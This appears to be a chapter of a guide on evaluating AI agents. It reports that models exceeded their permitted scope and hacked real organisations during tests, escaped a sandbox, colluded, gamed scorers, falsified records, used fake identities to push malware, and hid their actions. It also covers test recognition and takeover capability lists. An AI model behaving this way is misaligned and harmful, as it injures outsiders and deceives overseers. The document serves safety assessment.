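AI research involves writing code, running experiments, choosing what to work on, and judging what the results mean. Agents are much better at the first two than the last two, and a single overall score would not show this difference.

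Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, because engineers still direct and review the work, and people ask for more code when it is easier to produce.

Agents can also run experiments for days. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University took two papers that other researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, gave an agent each paper's research question, and asked those researchers to mark its work. Kapoor's team calls this a shadow evaluation. Nature reported in August 2026 that the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per project. It completed hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own fabrications, but the researchers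 who marked its work gave it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other.

The agent's main problem was poor judgement. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and credit unused, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped. Two projects are a small sample, though. Some researchers also thought that tighter scaffolding would fix part of the problem.

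There is less evidence about choosing research directions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude made the same choice, then a better choice than the researcher's would count as a failure.

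*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested a similar skill in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method.

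### Three results that seem to disagree

The best-known measurements of AI research give very different impressions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

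In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

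The third result comes from a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% by a more generous count, but it also made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

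Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A research group using these agents would therefore have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

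Epoch AI tested two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the published method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on reproducing it after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. A shortage of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also struggled to carry out an idea that had already been published.

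All three results can be true because they measure different things. Anthropic estimated AI's share of a large body of supervised work, Google DeepMind measured the pace of the whole company, and Epoch AI tested whether an agent could complete a project alone. An agent could lead a quarter of the tasks and still fail a whole project because it does one step badly.

As with the fast copy of the shop manager that still had to wait for a sample, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

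overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 26% of the work became four times faster, the company as a whole would become about 1.24 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the company would be only 1.35 times faster. A gain of that size could be hard to see in an index that moves unevenly from one model to the next.

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument about code. If researchers spend half their time coding and nothing can replace the other half, their output would at most double even if AI wrote all their code instantly. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. The limit may be too strict, because researchers could use quickly written code to replace some of their thinking, for example by testing ten ideas instead of debating which one is best.

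### Newer evidence of acceleration

The strongest evidence that AI research is speeding up came out in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined the company's internal data over 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

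*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

The estimated speed-up depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most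 informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Other recent results are mixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with one task and an easily measured goal.

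METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no clear acceleration in public records on seven optimisation problems, including file compression and computer chess. It did find acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws. Public records may lag behind what companies know, but the difference between fields is a reason not to assume that progress in one carries over to all the others.

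Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress. His claim doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding, because AI could contribute a lot while the overall pace stays the same if new improvements are getting harder to find. The October finding is better evidence about pace because it came with measurements.

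In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR lends this some support, having found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the extrapolation assumes that agents will learn to choose and judge research about as quickly as they learned to code. Even if they do, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds, progress could be slowed by limits on computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks that software can check, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

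AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but how much is still very uncertain. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, an assessor who used to repeat tests every year would need to repeat them every four to nine months. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, because current forecasts rely on trends that are easy to measure. Tracking it this way would help assessors notice if agents started to get better at choosing and judging research.

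### What happened in a real laboratory

Tests of weapons-related science range from written questions to laboratory work. Written questions are cheap and safe to use, but a model can answer them well without being much help to someone with no laboratory experience.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 without the developers' safety filters. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

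The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

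The benefit may have been small because people learn manual skills more easily by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer that an expert would reject. Participants who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly.

A written test found a much larger effect. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people using only the internet. That is less than 4.7 times the chance. If 20% of people could write such a plan without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% could with it. The laboratory trial shows how much of this large gain can disappear when people try to carry out the work.

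The trial is well over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. It is most useful as a baseline for repeating the trial with current models, ideally with more people or easier tasks so that more participants succeed.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses one capability threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

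These thresholds require different tests. For known weapons, the main worry is that AI could let many more people do what a few experts already can, so a trial should recruit novices. For novel weapons, the worry is that AI could help experts do what no one has done before. Testing that requires skilled participants, who are scarce, and evaluators have no known answer to check their work against.

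CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The work depended on expert researchers and extensive laboratory screening, so it is good evidence that AI can extend what a strong laboratory can do, but it provides very little evidence about what novices could do with AI.

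### Help for a person and action by an agent

An agent acting alone would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials, and get people or machines to do the physical work. The novices in the trial could do that work themselves, and the organisers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Suppliers and laboratory staff could refuse the agent at several points, though not all of them check orders carefully. CSIS notes that the United States government's updated rules for screening orders of synthetic genetic material were overdue.

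The lack of a laboratory limits agents much less in AI research than in biology. A developer's agents already work on its computers, with access to its code and experiments, so a better research agent can be useful as soon as it is deployed. In biology, the same improvement in reasoning would mostly help people who already have a laboratory. An assessor should therefore test separately how much a model helps a person and how much an agent can do with the tools and equipment it controls.

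### Measuring the distance from harm

CSIS suggests measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm. It compares the actor's skills and resources to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible to a gate. A state laboratory starts near the top of the ladder and a novice near the bottom. The assessor records what the actor already has, which obstacle the model weakens and by how much, and which obstacles remain. The assessor should also record any help the model gives defenders.

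Invented figures show why the starting point matters. Suppose a harm requires three stages, which are making a workable plan, getting the right materials and succeeding in the laboratory. Each percentage is the chance of passing a stage after passing the ones before it.

| Actor | Plan | Materials | Laboratory work | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 1% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Novice with AI | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.04% |
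| Trained scientist without AI | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Trained scientist with AI | 90% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% |

AI raises the scientist's chance of success by 4.5 percentage points and the novice's by 0.03, so helping one scientist adds as much danger as helping 150 novices. This holds even though the novice becomes four times as likely to succeed and the scientist only 1.5 times as likely. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try. Making materials harder to get would reduce the danger from both groups. Halving the chance of getting them would halve every figure in the table's last column, however good the model was.

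The real stages are much harder to estimate, and evaluators can't safely test some of them at all. The height of a gate also shows only how hard the harm is to cause, so the assessor has to record its severity separately. Even so, the method makes a result much harder to misread than a bare score. The laboratory trial could go into an assessment like this:

AI models from mid-2025 made no detectable difference to whether novices with a stocked laboratory completed the three core tasks. The models may have made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial did not test whether novices could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project.

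The method also works for AI research. The entry "Fable 5 cut the human work needed to match an earlier result from eight hours to 4.4" describes a change in what a research team can do. A fuller entry would add that the team already had a clear goal and an automatic way to measure success, and that people still chose the project.

The furniture agent's entry for biological and chemical weapons can be short because the agent has no laboratory, no account with a supplier of controlled materials, and no staff who could do the work. Even a much better score in biology would barely bring it closer to causing harm. The assessor would need to reassess this risk if the owner started selling garden chemicals and let the agent order them.

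## Judging what the agent would do from tests and real incidents

The tests described so far measure what an agent can do when somebody asks it to try. They don't settle whether the furniture agent would send a fake invoice to meet a sales target.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 shows how little a capability test can reveal about propensity. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The same month, Anthropic (2026) rated the model's alignment risk, the danger from conduct its developer didn't intend, as "very low". In July, Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations during a hacking exercise. METR's conclusion about the model's capabilities may well have been correct, but it didn't address how the model would behave.

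### When the agent recognises a test

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. For example, the furniture agent might notice that its customers all write like language models and conclude that it is in a test. If it then behaves better than it would with real customers, the test result will be too favourable.

If an agent behaves well in all 200 of an assessor's staged situations, and those situations are just like real work, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1.5% of the time. But if the agent recognises nine in ten of the situations as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 20 results are evidence of how it behaves in real work. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour then rises to about 14%, and the assessor may not know which 20 results to look at.

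Reading an agent's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if it writes that suspicion down. In a 2025 review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the argument didn't apply to simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, and that Anthropic's conclusions about how the model tends to behave might therefore be overconfident.

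Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. An agent that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, much as people do in video games. This is harmless if the agent is right, but dangerous if it mistakes the real world for a test.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by checking 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on 30 July.

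That check had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

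The same outside partner had built all four exercises. In each, Anthropic asked a model to find hidden text on a fictional company's computers. The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access and didn't say which systems were off limits. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | Consequences for outsiders | How it ended |
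|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious software package, and it entered a security company's live database | Time ran out while it was preparing a second package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in one run it deleted a user's account and read chat histories | In the run studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
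| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

The damage could have been much worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, and the public software library removed the package within an hour. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. An AI company that has reported no such incidents may not have looked for them.

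In July, Anthropic judged that the incident involving Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage, but by September it was most concerned about the one involving Mythos 5, because of how that model had reasoned. An assessor should record conduct and damage separately, since the damage depends partly on who happens to be exposed to the agent's actions.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, which seemed a reasonable mistake because they had been told in their instructions that there was no internet. The company was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target.

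By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models, citing recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The September assessment supported this diagnosis with experiments, though it called motivated reasoning "biased reasoning". Anthropic also acknowledged that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based mainly on what Claude said.

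The research model's reassuring result was also hard to reproduce. When Anthropic restarted the model from just before it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic doesn't know how closely linked the model's decisions are. If each group of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop.

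All of this is Anthropic's account of its own products. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In October, METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review is no substitute for an independent look at the transcripts, because it was based solely on Anthropic's August risk report and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

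### Rerunning the incidents with one detail changed

In the reruns mentioned earlier, Anthropic changed one detail partway through an incident. This tests a model's behaviour without relying on its explanation of itself.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes 79% of the time. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of the evidence. Some of this gap is to be expected because the copies were asked directly, but the original model had left the question unaddressed for only 27% of the evidence. It had described another 72% as part of the simulation.

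When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its attack, the share of reruns in which the model mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, but in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

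A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but not for long. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continues because it has already started. If the furniture agent behaves similarly, a rule the owner gives it in the morning may have little effect by the afternoon.

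Mythos 5 also seemed not fully candid. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. The model's claim that it was in a simulation also misled one of the company's monitoring programs, which would probably have missed the incident.

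Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and further proof of that affected its behavior less than information about permission did. It acted against the company in 69% of unchanged reruns and in 67% of those with further proof. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. In reruns without a notice or instruction, the model questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

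The research model mainly needed a way to end its task, which had become impossible when its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic told it that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, it stopped every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the task running.

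### A decision made during training

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. The company had developed training exercises that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version with these exercises and another without them. The first version did slightly better on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one.

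Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model. A developer can therefore make a model more reckless unintentionally by choosing the version its staff prefer to work with.

### Staging the situation again

A few incidents can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built mock hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. An automated auditor simulated the outside world and tried to bring out bad behaviour. The company counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

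Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. But progress hasn't been steady, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of runs. Outside hacking, in simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

The obvious objection is that the test provokes the behaviour it measures. The task was impossible, the auditor was looking for misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real work. In every severely harmful run, the model's output also correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way, and an agent isn't dangerous if it misbehaves only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt.

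The real incidents are the best answer to this objection, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings a simulation when they were real. Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 30% of the situations it believes are fake and in none that it believes are real. It will do harm in 3 of every 10,000 real situations if it mistakes one in a thousand for a simulation, and in 3 of every 100 if it mistakes one in ten. The replication rates help estimate how often the agent acts harmfully when it believes a situation is fake, but an assessor also needs to know how often it mistakes reality for a test.

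### When the goal conflicts with the rules

Anthropic tested one possible cause of such behaviour in a more controlled way. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that a model could pass by cheating. It then put this version and eight ordinary Anthropic models in a simplified copy of the situation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Each model could pass its test only by breaking the rules, so its goal of scoring highly conflicted with its instructions.

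The version trained on flawed exercises attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and none of the ordinary models did. This is fairly strong evidence that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to do much more harmful things to pass a test.

This scenario was artificial too. Anthropic made the weaknesses deliberately simple, and the model could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. The setup arguably encouraged the attack strongly, but the ordinary models didn't carry it out under the same conditions, so the setup alone can't explain the difference.

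The ordinary models' 0% score isn't very reassuring, though, because one of them, Mythos 5, had attacked real organisations in a different exercise. If the furniture agent refuses to forge an invoice in one staged conflict, the assessor can't conclude that it would also refuse to hide a loss.

These experiments also provide little evidence about resistance to shutdown. The research model readily ended its own task when it had permission, but accepting an owner's order to stop while the goal is still within reach is a harder test. An assessor would need to test this separately by ordering the agent to shut down before it has finished.

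### Seven hundred agents and one company

The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than any of Anthropic's incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it developed over about five days in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in which an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

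The agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. No such scorer existed, and they could have got full marks by submitting their answers.

Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents had clear instructions about which method counted, and they worked hard to get around them. They also understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

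METR staff carried out this investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so it is more independent than Anthropic's account of its own incidents. It still has serious limits. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident that they would have. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own findings the same day and still hasn't disclosed everything.

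### Fake identities on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It didn't specifically tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

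In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The model complained to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

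In its own four incidents, by contrast, Anthropic had found that no model tried to hide what it had done. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic later assessed the AISI case as severe and described overreach and dishonesty. An assessor who had seen only the four earlier incidents would have underestimated how far the same model might go.

Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. In several runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. In other runs, it had everything it needed and went beyond the task anyway. AISI still isn't sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

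| Case | Goal the testers set | Access | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Find hidden text at a fictional company | Internet left open by mistake | Attacks on real organisations |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Attack test programs in one permitted way | A sealed environment that the agents got out of | Mass cooperation, attempts to cheat the scoring, and an attack on a real company |
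| AISI | Solve a simulated hacking challenge | Internet open on purpose | Fake identities, pressure on a real person, and offers to help other agents |

Other developers have had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. According to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's model entered real companies' systems. In both cases, the model broke into systems outside the test its developer was running.

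The Next Web attributes Anthropic's four incidents to the suppliers of the tests rather than to four separate model failures. This is right about the immediate cause, since a properly sealed exercise would have prevented all four. It explains the wider pattern less well, because AISI opened the internet on purpose and OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment. Better containment would reduce the harm in all these cases, but it wouldn't make the agents less willing to cause it.

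### Devotion to a task and the pursuit of power

The incidents show that current agents can pursue a task for many hours, past the point where a sensible person would have stopped, and harm strangers in the process. They also show that instrumental goals can arise outside a simulation. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. Nobody had suggested any of these steps.

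There is much less evidence that the agents wanted power for longer than the task required. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, and in the first three incidents it disclosed, it found that no model had copied itself elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, which an agent that valued its own continued operation wouldn't have done. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining OpenAI agents, at least some of them just told the others or waited.

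The OpenAI agents were not always single-minded about their own tasks either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail those tasks, because the results might help the other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to work with other agents could explain this. Whatever the cause, their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the group is a problem for any safety plan that relies on agents competing with one another.

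None of this rules out long-term power-seeking. The runs lasted hours or days, too short to reveal a plan that would unfold over years. An agent with a hidden long-term aim might also have good reason to behave normally in a hacking exercise. The investigators of the OpenAI case didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. In its July review, Anthropic found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten out of 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic's figure includes many runs in which the agent may have had no reason or opportunity to attack outsiders. Both figures come from exercises in which agents were told to hack, with some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the furniture agent's true rate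 could be far below either figure.

### Testing the furniture agent's conduct

The best test for the furniture agent would copy the conditions that caused trouble in these incidents, without the hacking. For example, the owner could ask for a 20% rise in December revenue when the warehouse is almost empty. A good agent would report that it can't reach the target, while a reckless one might sell benches that don't exist or decide that the customers are probably simulated.

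The assessor should run this test many times. If the agent cheats in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance of seeing no cheating in ten runs, and about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60. Some runs should be long, with the rules stated only at the start, to check whether the agent still follows them later. Others should give the agent an explicit option to give up. If that option stops the cheating, the owner can easily add it to the agent's normal instructions.

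Anthropic now advises the organisations that test its models to write limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", instead of claims, such as "there is no internet". If a claim turns out to be false, as this one did in July, the agent has to guess what its owner wanted. The owner of the furniture firm should likewise tell the agent not to use the saved payment cards, even if the server is supposed to block access to them.

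Even a careful test will miss some behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most worrying conduct appeared only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute therefore recommends giving agents access in stages and monitoring how they use it. For the furniture agent, that could mean a low card limit for a month, with somebody checking its reports against the bank statement every week.

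## Ranking the capabilities by how much attention they need

An assessor who tests the furniture agent's planning, hacking, persuasion and honesty will probably find something to worry about in each. Nobody has time to follow up everything, and a developer deciding which tests to build next has the same problem on a larger scale. Published lists of dangerous capabilities are a reasonable place to start, though they generally don't rank their entries.

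### Four published lists

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group guide to the book, summarises them. A system could use intelligence amplification to make itself smarter, strategising to overcome opposition, social manipulation to win support, and hacking to steal money and hardware. Technology research could give it weapons or surveillance, and economic productivity could pay for the rest. Bostrom defined these powers relative to the other agents around, so skill at hacking would stop being a superpower if defenders became equally good.

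Sotala (2018) thought the usual focus on superintelligence was too narrow, because a system with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as dangerous, even if it was bad at everything else (*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). Sotala concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumed there were others. According to the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such abilities could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

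Sotala also distinguished a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI system dominate the world completely, from a major strategic advantage, which would let it cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. The ranking of capabilities depends partly on which of these an assessor has in mind. Taking over the world and keeping it would require excellent strategy, but killing ten million people might not, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could already do that with ordinary human intelligence.

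An agent might also act long before it was likely to succeed. If it expected a rival AI system to act first, a plan with a small chance of success could still be its best option. Sotala therefore expected, at least in one scenario, that some systems with one or two dangerous skills would do catastrophic damage before people contained them.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that developers should test for. It focuses on harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whether a person misuses the model or the model is misaligned. The list leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although these would help with many kinds of harm.

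Bengio and colleagues' list of seven capabilities covers only loss of control. They discuss hacking and weapons in separate chapters on misuse, so omitting those skills from the list doesn't mean they consider them less dangerous.

| Capability | Bostrom, 2014 | Sotala, 2018 | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion |
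| Hacking | Hacking | Cyberwarfare | Cyber-offence | Not listed |
| Strategy and planning | Strategising | Not listed | Long-horizon planning, political strategy | Agentic capabilities |
| Weapons science | Part of technology research | Biological warfare | Weapons acquisition | Not listed |
| AI research | Intelligence amplification | Not listed | AI development | Not listed |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Not listed | Part of self-proliferation | Not listed |
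| Copying itself | Not listed | Not listed | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Deception | Not listed | Not listed | Deception | Deception |
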